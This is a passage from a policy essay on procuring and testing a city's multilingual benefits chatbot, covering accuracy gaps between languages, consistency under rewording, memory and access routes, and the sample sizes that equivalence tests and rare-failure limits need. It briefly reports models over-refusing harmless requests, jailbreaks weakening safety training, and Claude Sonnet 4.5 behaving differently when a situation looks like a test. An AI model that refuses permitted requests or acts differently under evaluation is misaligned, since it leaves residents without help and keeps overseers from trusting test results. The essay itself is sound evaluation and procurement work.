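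Accuracy has nevertheless improved. In 2024, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that 48 percent of answers in English and Spanish combined contained incorrect information. In the 2026 voting study, 12 percent of English answers and 18 percent of Spanish ones were wrong or outdated. The questions and scoring differed, so the exact improvement is uncertain. *SWORD* (2026) found that two older models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, had particular trouble rejecting false statements in Korean and Japanese, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 did not. De la Fuente and colleagues doubt that general progress will close the remaining gap in Spanish, because most of the gap comes from omissions. That is plausible, but one round of tests cannot establish it.

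### Refusals and safety

Refusals of ordinary questions have almost disappeared in some newer models. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o declined 2 percent of questions in Zulu and 1.5 percent in Swahili but none in English. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06 percent overall, and Gemini 3 Flash answered everything. These counts include only explicit refusals, so they exclude vague, unhelpful answers.

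Earlier research on harmful requests had generally found that safety training worked worst in languages with little text online. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for randomness, in ten languages. They collected ten answers to every request, 1.9 million in all. Many GPT configurations fit the earlier pattern and were least safe in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including every configuration of xAI's Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22 percent of harmful requests in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. It had usually understood the Bengali requests, since only about 2 percent of its answers to them suggested otherwise.

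English is therefore a poor baseline for safety. A supplier whose chatbot gave unsafe answers 22 percent of the time in English could meet the contract if the rate in Spanish was within 3 percentage points of that. Setting the same maximum rate of unsafe answers for every language avoids this. Answers in less-resourced languages also varied more from run to run, so the tester needs more runs in those languages to measure the noise floor.

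The city also has to test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, gave almost no unsafe answers, but only because it also refused many harmless requests in every language. A benefits chatbot could similarly refuse to explain how to correct a mistaken income figure because the question looks like one about fraud.

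### The joint tests by safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called NAAIMES, ran a pilot test in November 2024. Vij and colleagues describe its second exercise, which used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human reviewers judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 percent of English. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. On privacy, English scored up to 14 points lower than some other languages.

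The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of two models behaved safely in about 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller in about 14 to 35 percent. The larger model was safest in English, but the smaller one was not, and no language was consistently safer across kinds of task. Two AI graders disagreed with the human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases.

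These exercises are more useful as lessons in method than as evidence about products, because the institutes did not publish which model got which score and the main results come from single runs. The third exercise had 156 tasks per language, so a 2-point difference amounts to about three tasks. Translation also broke some of the tools, for instance when a name changed in the task but not in the software that had to recognize it. A city that connects its chatbot to a benefits database could have the same fault and mistake it for a weakness of the model.

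### Three languages and a 3-point limit

Suppose the city checks the translations and the graders, then tests 1,000 cases in each of three languages. In this invented example, the chatbot is right in 92 percent of cases in English, 90 percent in Spanish and 78 percent in Haitian Creole. Creole speakers therefore get wrong answers nearly three times as often as English speakers. The contract requires accuracy in every language to be within 3 points of English, so the minimum is 89 percent. Spanish passes by one point, though a later section explains why that margin may be too thin. Creole falls 11 points short, far more than chance could explain with 1,000 cases.

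If the supplier cannot fix this before launch, the city could exclude Creole. The chatbot would then give no wrong answers in Creole, but Creole speakers would still need information. According to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Working Toward an Equitable Chatbot for NJ SNAP Services* (2025), the state's food assistance website was only in English and sent other users to Google's translation service, which gave inconsistent and confusing results. A Creole speaker might use the same service to translate the chatbot's English answers, and the city would not know how often she was misled. Exclusion also takes some work. Models often reply in languages that they do not officially support, so the chatbot would have to recognize Creole and say, in Creole, where else to get help.

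The city could instead route Creole speakers to a human. This is the most accurate option if the city has enough staff who speak the language and know the rules. Handling 500 conversations a month at 15 minutes each would take 125 staff hours, most of a full-time job. New Jersey's unemployment office relied on bilingual call center agents to help with translations on top of their normal duties, an arrangement U.S. Digital Response calls unsustainable. A long wait would also be unequal service, so the city should set a maximum response time.

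A third choice is to set a separate accuracy floor for Creole and disclose the error rate. The contract might require 75 percent accuracy at launch and 85 percent a year later. The chatbot would tell users in Creole that it makes mistakes in about one answer in five, and give them a phone number. This keeps the service available and gives the supplier a target it can meet. But a resident who is wrongly told she doesn't qualify may still never call, despite the warning.

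Combining the last two options seems best for this city. The chatbot could answer simple questions in Creole, such as where to apply, under the separate floor, but pass the conversation to a person before telling anyone that they probably do not qualify. This would take much less staff time than routing everyone to a person, and would protect residents from the most harmful mistake. Excluding Creole from the chatbot would be easier to defend if accuracy in the language were 50 percent instead of 78.

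### Whether strict parity would drive out small languages

Critics of strict parity can reasonably object that the rule rewards suppliers for leaving languages out. A supplier that offers Creole at 78 percent breaches the 3-point limit, while one that does not offer Creole complies. Improving performance in a small language means paying for translators, reviewers and test cases, and brings in few users, so some suppliers would probably drop such languages or not bid.

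However, small languages are easy to neglect even without such a rule. The smaller agent in the third joint test officially supported only three of the nine languages. Even Spanish is often missing from American benefits chatbots. Rutgers School of Communication and Information reports that of 56 state and territorial websites for food assistance, 11 had a chatbot and only 4 supported Spanish in it. *Advancing Language Equity in Chatbot Design for New Jersey's Public Services* (2026), a later New Jersey State Policy Lab report by the same researchers, adds that some of the chatbots performed inconsistently in Spanish. Dropping the parity requirement would leave suppliers with little reason to improve their chatbots in these languages.

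A buyer can stop a supplier from withdrawing a language more easily than a regulator can. The city can list the languages in its tender, pay separately for each, and forbid the supplier to remove one without consent. The supplier will then raise its price or decline to bid, but the city will know what the language costs before it signs. A regulator that demands parity from every chatbot on the market usually doesn't decide which languages each one offers, so a company can avoid the requirement by offering fewer.

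A contract or regulation could set different rules for different languages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers for tests of dangerous capabilities, with full testing in priority languages and a minimum safety standard for those with few resources. For benefits advice, the rule could require parity with English in any language that many residents speak, and a separate minimum standard with access to a human in the rest. The ceiling on unsafe answers would apply to every language. The contract or regulation should also set a date or a number of speakers at which a language moves up to parity, because otherwise the supplier has no reason to exceed the minimum standard.

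## Testing whether wording, history or access route changes the answer

The city wants the benefits chatbot to give the same conclusion, rule and deadline to two residents who have the same income and household and write in the same language. It therefore has to test whether the answer changes with the wording of a request, the history behind it or the route by which it reaches the model. For example, a resident might ask "Do I qualify for the housing grant?" or "Would the city turn me down for the housing grant?" They might be new to the service, or they might have told the chatbot last month about a job they have since lost. They might use the city's website or send text messages.

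### Rewording the question

A wording test follows the steps of the paired test for gender, except that the tester rewrites the question instead of changing a name.

The difficult step is making sure a rewrite keeps the meaning. "I earn $1,500 a month" and "I take home $1,500 a month" sound alike, but the second usually means income after tax, which could change the correct answer. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, two judges checked that each rewrite kept the task's meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers discarded any rewrite that either judge rejected. The city's caseworkers could apply the same checks to its 1,000 cases.

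Average accuracy can hide the effect of wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put factual and mathematical questions to 13 models in several wordings. Overall accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but for some models up to 23 percent of questions were marked differently after rewording. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 1.5 points when the researchers counted its most common result across the wordings, but its mark had changed on 12.7 percent of the questions.

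Most of these models are old, and the researchers turned off random sampling, which hides how close each decision was. If a model is almost equally likely to answer yes or no, even a trivial change to the text may flip its answer. The city should test with the settings its residents will get.

Faghih and colleagues also measure the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. This would be a demanding standard for the city. Suppose the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time in each of five wordings. If it fails on the same questions in every wording, the share is 90 percent. If its errors are independent across wordings, the share is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Adding wordings can lower this share but cannot raise it, so a contract that uses it has to specify how many wordings to test.

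A model that answers one wording the same way every time may still answer another wording differently. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues put 50 medical dilemmas to 12 models ten times each, always in the same wording. In 82 percent of cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models picked the 20 most important genes from the same table of results under two similar prompts with slightly different emphasis. For some models the two lists had little in common, even though each prompt on its own produced stable lists. The models may partly have been following the difference in emphasis. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports no reliable average shift across four models and 262 reworded prompts, but individual answers may still have flipped.

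How often answers change also depends on the kind of rewording. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images and found that the rate of changed answers varied elevenfold between models. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed the fewest answers, while rephrasing whether a finding was present or absent, without changing the meaning, changed the most. The city should therefore include awkward negatives in its tests, such as "I'm not over the income limit, am I?"

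People also tell the same story in different ways. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared heavier reframing with ordinary paraphrases. Retelling situations in value-laden terms raised the flip rate by an average of 21 points above the paraphrase baseline, while more vivid narration did not raise it. A resident who writes "my landlord is driving us out of our home" may have the same income and rent as one who writes "my rent went up". If the city wants both to get the same answer about eligibility, the contract has to mention framing, because a supplier's system could pass a paraphrase test and still answer them differently.

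### What the system remembers

Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and use them in later answers. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured how much this makes real users' results differ from those of an ordinary test. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users, who each pasted the same 13 questions into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the questions repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without user history.

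When the question asked for five companies to consider, Tesla appeared in 93 percent of the answers generated without history but only 35 percent of those that users received. That could be useful personalization. But on a medical exam question with one correct answer, users between them received all four options, which is harder to defend. The researchers had picked exam questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this result doesn't show how often answers vary this much.

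Memory may not explain the whole difference, because a user's account also has a different system prompt and settings. Wang, Ho and Koyejo therefore simulated users by placing a past conversation or a short personal profile before each of 514 exam questions. On 23 percent of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer after a past conversation that it never gave in ten runs without added text. Some of this is chance, since ten more runs without added text would also have produced a few new answers. The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash is stronger because its scores with simulated users were consistently lower than in any run without added text. Both models are now old, and irrelevant history may affect a newer one less.

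The city could test its chatbot with four kinds of stored history:

- nothing at all
- an unrelated exchange, such as a question about library hours
- a relevant fact that is still true
- a relevant fact that is out of date, such as the job that the resident has lost

Every test question should restate the current facts so that the correct answer is the same each time. The chatbot may use its memory to save the resident some typing, but it must not replace the salary she has just given with an old one. In a more serious example, a recent lawsuit, which Pu and colleagues cite in the study described below, alleges that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a man's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in his lungs.

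An automatic grader can check whether a personalized answer gives the right deadline, but it may be a poor judge of whether the answer suits the person. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four AI judges could predict which parts of personalized research reports had satisfied users. None did better than always guessing the more common outcome. If the city pays for personalization, it should ask residents whether the personalized answers help them.

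A cheaper solution is to turn memory off. The supplier can then promise that every conversation starts from the same state, and the city can verify this in the settings. Residents would have to repeat themselves, which seems a minor inconvenience for a benefits advice service. Earlier messages in the same conversation would still influence the answer, so the test would need to include some longer conversations.

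### App, programming interface or the city's own setup

People can reach the same model by several routes. A consumer app such as ChatGPT adds the developer's own system prompt, filters and tools. A programming interface, or API, lets another program send requests to the model, and the customer writes most of the instructions. The city's chatbot uses an API with the city's instructions and documents. Researchers mostly test through the API because it is easy to automate.

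Benchmark scores from one access route don't transfer reliably to another. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat interface. The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate. They were also more repeatable, with two runs of the same question getting the same mark 96.9 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 percent through the chat interface.

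The access route can even change which model a buyer would choose as the less biased. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 versus 91.5 percent) but worse through the chat interface (90.8 versus 93.9 percent).

Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to close the gap by giving the API publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts. This made the API's answers about as variable as the apps' but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Randomness and reasoning settings didn't explain the gap either. The researchers could not confirm that the developers served exactly the same model through the apps and the API, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

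A test of access routes also needs to measure how often answers differ when the same question is repeated through the same route. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, ran 401 questions three times each through ChatGPT and the API for GPT-5.3 Instant. On bias questions without web search, two answers disagreed 8.9 percent of the time when both came from the API, 10 percent when both came from ChatGPT, and 13 percent when one came from each. Most of the disagreement between routes was therefore ordinary variation between runs, and the change of route added 3 to 4 percentage points.

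On safety questions, the API was 2.6 points more accurate than ChatGPT without web search, but 3.8 points less accurate with it. When both routes searched the web, only about 4 percent of the pages they cited for a question were the same. This difference in sources could matter more than the accuracy gap for a benefits chatbot, because the source determines which rule the resident is told.

Some behavior differs between access routes far more than accuracy does. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the differences were much smaller, and overall the chat interface behaved slightly worse than the API.

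The deployer's instructions can also have a large effect. *Safety-Flag* (2026) asked models to decide which messages broke a moderation policy. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, wrongly flagged 97 percent of the acceptable messages in one set. With a reworded policy, it wrongly flagged 49 percent. Larger models may be less sensitive, but the city should repeat its tests after every edit to the standing instructions, even one that seems harmless.

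### ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the API compared

The most detailed comparison of access routes, *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), concerns health advice. Pu, Chang and colleagues took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and submitted each one three times through every route. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health, a service within ChatGPT that can also draw on a user's medical records. They tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, with web search on, through the API and ordinary ChatGPT. They connected no medical records and used no memory or past conversations.

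| Average per answer, or share of answers | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Asks the user for more information | 54% | 76% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Contains "I can't" or "I cannot" | 10% | 6% | 1% | 42% | 25% |
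| Diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals beyond those in the question | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

The access route mainly affected how the answers read and how they engaged the user. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's and asked for more information. With GPT-5.4, both differences reversed. GPT-5.4's answers were longer in ChatGPT only because of a short preamble that the API did not produce. Without it, they averaged 380 words, fewer than the API's.

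Medical content differed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer added to what was in the question. On average, two GPT-5.3 answers from the same route shared 65 percent of the items that appeared in either one, compared with 62 percent when one answer came from ChatGPT and the other from the API. The route had no detectable effect on the level of care that the answers mentioned, from self-care to an emergency call. With GPT-5.4, answers from the two routes cited about the same number of web pages, but often different ones. Answers from different routes shared 11 percent of their pages, compared with about 17 percent for answers from the same route.

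The large differences in form are convincing, but the small differences in medical content are less so because the researchers made dozens of comparisons without adjusting for how many they made. They also did not judge whether the advice was right, and 50 questions are too few to rule out a rare but dangerous difference. The ChatGPT Health answers date from August 2026 and the others from April, although OpenAI's release notes list no update to GPT-5.3 Instant in between.

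ChatGPT Health also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, even though the researchers had selected it. All eight were about someone else's health. A tester who writes every question in the first person would miss this. Relatives often ask about benefits on behalf of a parent or a child, so the city's test cases should include such questions.

An auditor who uses only the API can learn something about the medical content of ChatGPT's answers, but not how readable they are or how often they include questions about missing details. The auditor also can't apply a standard correction, because the differences between the API and the app changed direction from one model version to the next. Pu and colleagues conclude that regulators should require developers of consumer health AI to give researchers automated access to the product as consumers experience it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues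 point out that an app's terms of service may currently forbid automated testing.

Unlike an outside researcher, a city can insist on testing its chatbot through the website and text messages that residents use. Developers' published API scores mainly help the city decide which models to consider.

### Training a model to be consistent

A supplier whose chatbot fails these tests can rewrite its instructions or train the model to answer more consistently. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025) tests the second approach on a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, using pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differ only in whether the person is a man or a woman.

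In group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to a group of related prompts, and a formula gives each answer a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely, while a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior. The reward here was

R = α × H + β × F, with α + β = 1

H measures how varied the text of an answer is, using Shannon entropy. The researchers treat this as a sign of how informative the answer is. F is higher when the answers for the man and the woman have similar entropy. The weights α and β set the balance between the two goals.

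Before training, the average entropy of answers about jobs was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women. Afterwards it was 4.56 for both. For investments, the gap narrowed from 0.21 to 0.03. But neither original gap was statistically significant, so there may have been little real bias to remove. Of the 51 questions in the detailed results, three showed a significant gap before training and two others did afterwards, but chance alone would produce two or three each time.

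A more basic flaw in the reward is that two answers can have equal entropy but different content. "Apply by May 12" and "Apply by May 21" have the same entropy, but a resident given the wrong date may miss the deadline. A supplier of benefits advice should instead reward answers that give the correct conclusion, rule and deadline.

Even with a better reward, training only on pairs whose answers should match could remove differences that residents need, much as an instruction to treat everyone the same can. Prabhune and colleagues accept that medical advice should vary with facts such as age and pregnancy, but they didn't test whether the trained model's advice still did. The city can test for this with its 200 cases in which the answer has to change.

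Training may also fail to carry over to situations it did not include. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. However, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception, and the best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on larger models. Those problems already had good public tests, but consistency in benefits advice does not have such tests. A supplier should therefore have to show that an improvement holds for wordings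 and histories it did not use in training.

Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A guarantee based on testing alone therefore also needs checks on real conversations.

### Listing the contexts

No supplier can honestly promise the same behavior in all contexts, and one that signs such a promise is gambling or relying on the city's inability to enforce it. Suppose the city tests its 1,000 cases in 20 wordings, with ten histories and by two access routes, and runs each combination five times. That produces two million answers, but residents will still use wordings the city didn't test. The supplier can't safely extrapolate from the tested contexts either, because the effect of an access route can reverse with the next model version and a fix may work only in the contexts used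 to train it.

A promise about listed contexts is feasible because both sides can test it. The list need not contain every sentence. It can describe how to produce the wordings, and the tester can then draw new ones that the supplier has never seen. To keep the cost down, the tester can pick a random combination of wording, history and route for each run instead of trying them all. The list for the benefits chatbot might look like this:

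| Context | Inside the promise | Outside the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Plain, clumsy, negative and emotional versions of a question, once caseworkers have confirmed that the facts are the same | Rewrites that change a fact; deliberate attempts to trick the chatbot |
| History | No history; up to ten earlier messages in the same conversation, including a fact that the resident later corrects | Longer conversations; memory from earlier visits, which the supplier turns off |
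| Route | The city's website and text messages, with the city's current instructions and documents | The developer's own app; other companies' services that use the same model |

The city can also shorten the list by turning off memory and offering two routes instead of five. Fewer combinations can then go wrong, and removing combinations costs less than testing them. The city should still compare the list with a sample of real conversations every few months. If many residents send 30 messages before they reach their question, the limit of ten is too low, and the city can pay the supplier to test longer conversations and add them to the promise.

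## Setting a limit and running enough tests to support it

Once the contract lists the contexts, it needs a limit on the difference between groups, and the tester needs enough answers to show that the chatbot stays within it. Suppose the reseller reports "no significant difference" between men and women after testing 50 households for each sex. The chatbot told 30 of the men and 25 of the women that they probably qualified. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 30 percent of the time, so the report is accurate, but a test this small can't rule out a true gap of 26 points against women.

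Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call treating "not significant" as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. In a contract, this mistake also gives suppliers an incentive to ask fewer test questions, because doing so makes them less likely to find a problem.

### Reversing the burden of proof

In an equivalence test, the parties first agree on the equivalence margin, the largest gap they will ignore. The tester then presumes that the true gap is at least that large. *Trials to assess equivalence* explains that, in medicine, the purpose of the trial is to disprove this presumption. If there is too little data to disprove it, the supplier does not pass.

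The usual method runs two tests, one for a gap in each direction, and allows each a 5 percent chance of error. This amounts to calculating a 90 percent confidence interval, a range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, and checking that all of it lies inside the margin. With a 5-point margin, an interval from 1 point in men's favor to 3 points in women's favor passes, but the reseller's interval, from 6 points in women's favor to 26 in men's, does not. Drug regulators use the same rule for generic drugs, and *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) applies it to medical AI.

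A model can have a real gap between languages and still pass if the gap is smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared each model's scores on puzzles in English and Korean with a 10-point margin, and all 12 models that scored high enough to compare passed. Four of them had detectable gaps, the largest of which, 4.8 points, would breach the city's 3-point limit for languages.

For languages, the city needs to rule out a gap in only one direction, since it has no reason to reject a chatbot whose Spanish is better than its English. An equivalence test, which checks both directions, can reject a system for being better. In *AltRA-Test*'s (2026) simulations of AI graders, an equivalence test passed the better graders 3 percent of the time, while a "not worse than people" test passed them 98 percent of the time. The one-directional test also needs fewer answers. For gender, the city should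 still test both directions.

### How many answers a margin needs

Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* use this formula for the number of answers in each group:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × π × (1 − π) / d²

Here π is the share of favorable answers and d is the margin. The two z values come from the normal curve and reflect the risks that each side accepts. If a chatbot whose gap equals the margin may pass 5 percent of the time, z₁ is 1.645. If a chatbot with no gap should pass 80 percent of the time, z₂ is 1.282. With half the answers favorable and a margin of 5 points,

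n = 2 × 2.927² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,713

For a margin of 2 points, the number rises to about 10,700, because halving the margin quadruples the count.

These figures assume that each group consists of different people. A paired test needs fewer cases, because both versions share the same income, rent and household. If there is no average gap, the number of pairs is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × F / d²

where F is the flip rate. At 13.3 percent, the flip rate that Pan and colleagues found in their income test, a 5-point margin takes about 460 pairs and a 2-point margin about 2,850.

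The city's draft specification sets a 2-point limit for each of ten programs but provides only 100 test cases per program, enough to support a limit of about 11 points. The city could instead set a limit of 5 points for each program and 2 points overall. Even 460 cases per program would be too few, because a completely fair chatbot would then pass each program's test 80 percent of the time but pass all ten, if the tests are independent, only 11 percent of the time. Raising its chance of passing all ten to 80 percent would take about 820 cases per program, or 8,200 in all. Caseworkers can't write that many by hand, but software could generate them by varying incomes and household sizes, and caseworkers could check a sample.

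The formulas also assume that the true gap is zero, which Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* calls optimistic. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases per language, the chatbot was right in 92 percent of cases in English and 90 percent in Spanish, a shortfall one point inside the 3-point limit. If the chatbot was right in only one of the two languages in 10 percent of cases, the 90 percent interval for the shortfall would run from 0.4 to 3.6 points, so Spanish would not pass. If the true shortfall is 2 points, showing that it is below 3 would take about 6,200 cases, nine times as many as if the languages were equal. A supplier that wants to pass with fewer cases has to build a chatbot whose true shortfall is well inside the limit.

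### Groups, languages and repeated answers

Suppose the guarantee covers eight groups in each of ten languages, which makes 80 combinations. At about 1,700 answers per combination, the test needs about 137,000 answers for a 5-point margin. A 2-point margin requires about 856,000. With these totals, a fair chatbot still has only an 80 percent chance of passing each comparison. If it must pass all of them, the totals have to be roughly two and a half times as large.

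Testing with real residents is harder than testing with invented ones, because the tester cannot create more members of a small group. Watson and colleagues calculate how many patients it takes to show that a diagnostic model catches a disease about equally often in two groups. With their default settings and a wide margin, the total is about 900 if the groups are the same size and 2,600 if one group makes up a tenth of the patients. If only 1 percent of patients have the disease, the total can exceed 30,000.

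A supplier may try to reach these totals by asking the same questions repeatedly. But a chatbot that misreads the rules for one household will probably misread them again on the next run, so repeated answers are worth less than new cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction:

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of answers per case and ρ is how strongly they resemble one another, from 0 to 1. If the city runs 1,000 cases ten times each and ρ is 0.8, its 10,000 answers are worth about 1,200 independent ones.

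Translations of one question are not independent tests either. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent made the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, too small by a factor of 1.88. The items gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. The same problem applies to paraphrases, so Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats each question and its six paraphrases as a single unit.

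Some repetition is still worthwhile. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

### Average, worst-group and per-case limits

The contract also has to specify what the margin applies to. An average limit, which applies to the mean gap across all groups, needs the fewest tests because it pools everyone's answers. But a 2-point average limit would pass a chatbot that treats seven of eight groups alike and puts the eighth 16 points behind. Kaplan found a similar problem when measuring how models changed after further training. The overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change, although two of them had clearly shifted.

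A worst-group limit applies to the group with the largest gap, so a good result for one group cannot make up for a bad result for another. The city cannot apply this limit directly to the raw scores, because chance alone produces gaps between them. If eight groups all have a true rate of 50 percent and the tester collects 1,700 answers from each, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 3.4 points on average. Each group therefore needs its own equivalence test, which is why the totals grow so quickly.

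A per-case limit caps how much the probability of a yes may differ between the two versions of each household's case. It is the only one of these limits that would catch the pattern described earlier, in which women lose 17 points in half of the cases and gain 17 in the other half. Repeated runs of the same case count in full here because the limit applies to each household individually. Ruling out a 17-point shift in an evenly balanced case takes about 150 runs of each version, so the 500 borderline cases in the city's original set would need 150,000 answers. A 5-point limit would need 1.7 million, and the result would still cover only those 500 households.

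For the benefits chatbot, a worst-group limit for each program and language seems the best basis for a promise. The city can still look for per-case shifts without trying to prove that none exist. It could run every borderline case 20 times, pick the 50 with the largest shifts and test those again. The second round has to use new runs, because some of the 50 will have shown large shifts only by chance.

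### Rare but serious failures

Some mistakes are so harmful that the contract should limit how often they happen at all, such as telling a resident who has fled a violent partner to ask him for his pay slips. If the chatbot makes such a mistake with probability p, the chance that n independent tests find none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs this chance to be 5 percent or less:

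(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a system passes n tests without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for a small failure rate p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A run of 3,000 tests without a failure therefore supports a claim that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. Supporting a promise of at most one failure in ten million takes about 30 million tests without a failure, which would last almost a year at one test per second.

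Many published safety tests are far smaller. Kaur calculates that a test with no failures on a widely used set of 520 harmful requests supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.57 percent. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 requests would have a 59 percent chance of completing that set without a failure.

Requiring zero failures is also hard on good suppliers. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the promised maximum, would pass 3,000 tests without a failure only 22 percent of the time. The contract could instead allow one failure and require about 4,700 tests. If the supplier wants a separate certificate for each of the 80 combinations, the tester also has to limit the chance that any certificate is wrong. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) does this by dividing the allowed chance of error by the number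 of certificates. Each of the 80 certificates would then require about 7,400 tests without a failure, up from 3,000.

Even at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, a chatbot that answers 500,000 questions a year would fail about 500 times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies ways to estimate such rates with fewer tests. One way is to split a rare failure into a chain of more common steps and multiply their probabilities. The estimates can be too high or too low, so they are probably more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for proving compliance.

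Skilled testers who deliberately try to cause a failure can also save effort. Suppose they succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe chatbot and 10 percent against a safe one. Kaur shows that one unsuccessful attempt would be as informative as about 4,400 clean answers in a passive test to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1 percent from half that rate. These success rates are invented, so to use this method the city would have to measure the testers' real success rate on a chatbot it knows to be unsafe.

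### Certifying a defined range of prompts

The city can't test every prompt, but it can test a random sample and draw a conclusion about the range of prompts it came from. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, turned this into a formal certificate. They took sentences about occupations and wrote two prompts for each that differed only in whether they concerned a man or a woman. They drew 50 random openings, such as strings of random text or altered versions of instructions known to weaken safety training, and put each in front of both prompts. An automatic detector judged whether each pair of answers showed bias.

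The certificate is a range for the probability that a new pair, drawn in the same way, will get unbiased answers. If all 50 pairs get unbiased answers, the range is 93 to 100 percent at 95 percent confidence, so up to 7 percent of pairs could still get biased ones. With 1,000 pairs and no biased answers, the lower end would rise to 99.6 percent. The certificate also depends on the detector, which agreed with human judgments of bias in 76 percent of cases.

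A certificate covers only the distribution of prompts the tester sampled from. For Mistral 7B, an older model, the average range was 92 to 100 percent when the prompts opened with random text and 22 to 42 percent when they opened with altered instructions, even though the occupations were the same. The certificate also applies to the average prompt in the distribution, not the worst one.

The same limit applies to ordinary questions. Suppose one in 1,000 of the city's test households is self-employed, and the chatbot always gives self-employed women worse answers than men. The test will find a problem in 0.1 percent of pairs, but if a tenth of real residents are self-employed, the problem affects a tenth of the women who use the service. The contract should therefore describe how to draw the households as well as the wordings. A later paper, *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025),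 presents a programming language for writing such descriptions, so the parties could attach the exact sampling program to their contract.

Mathematical proofs can give stronger guarantees for small neural networks. For a network that approves loans based on a few numbers, a verification program can start with a range of inputs, such as all incomes from $15,000 to $20,000 and either sex, and calculate the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could produce. If every possible final score is above the approval threshold, no applicant in that range can be refused because of sex. The proof covers every input in the range, so it involves no sampling error.

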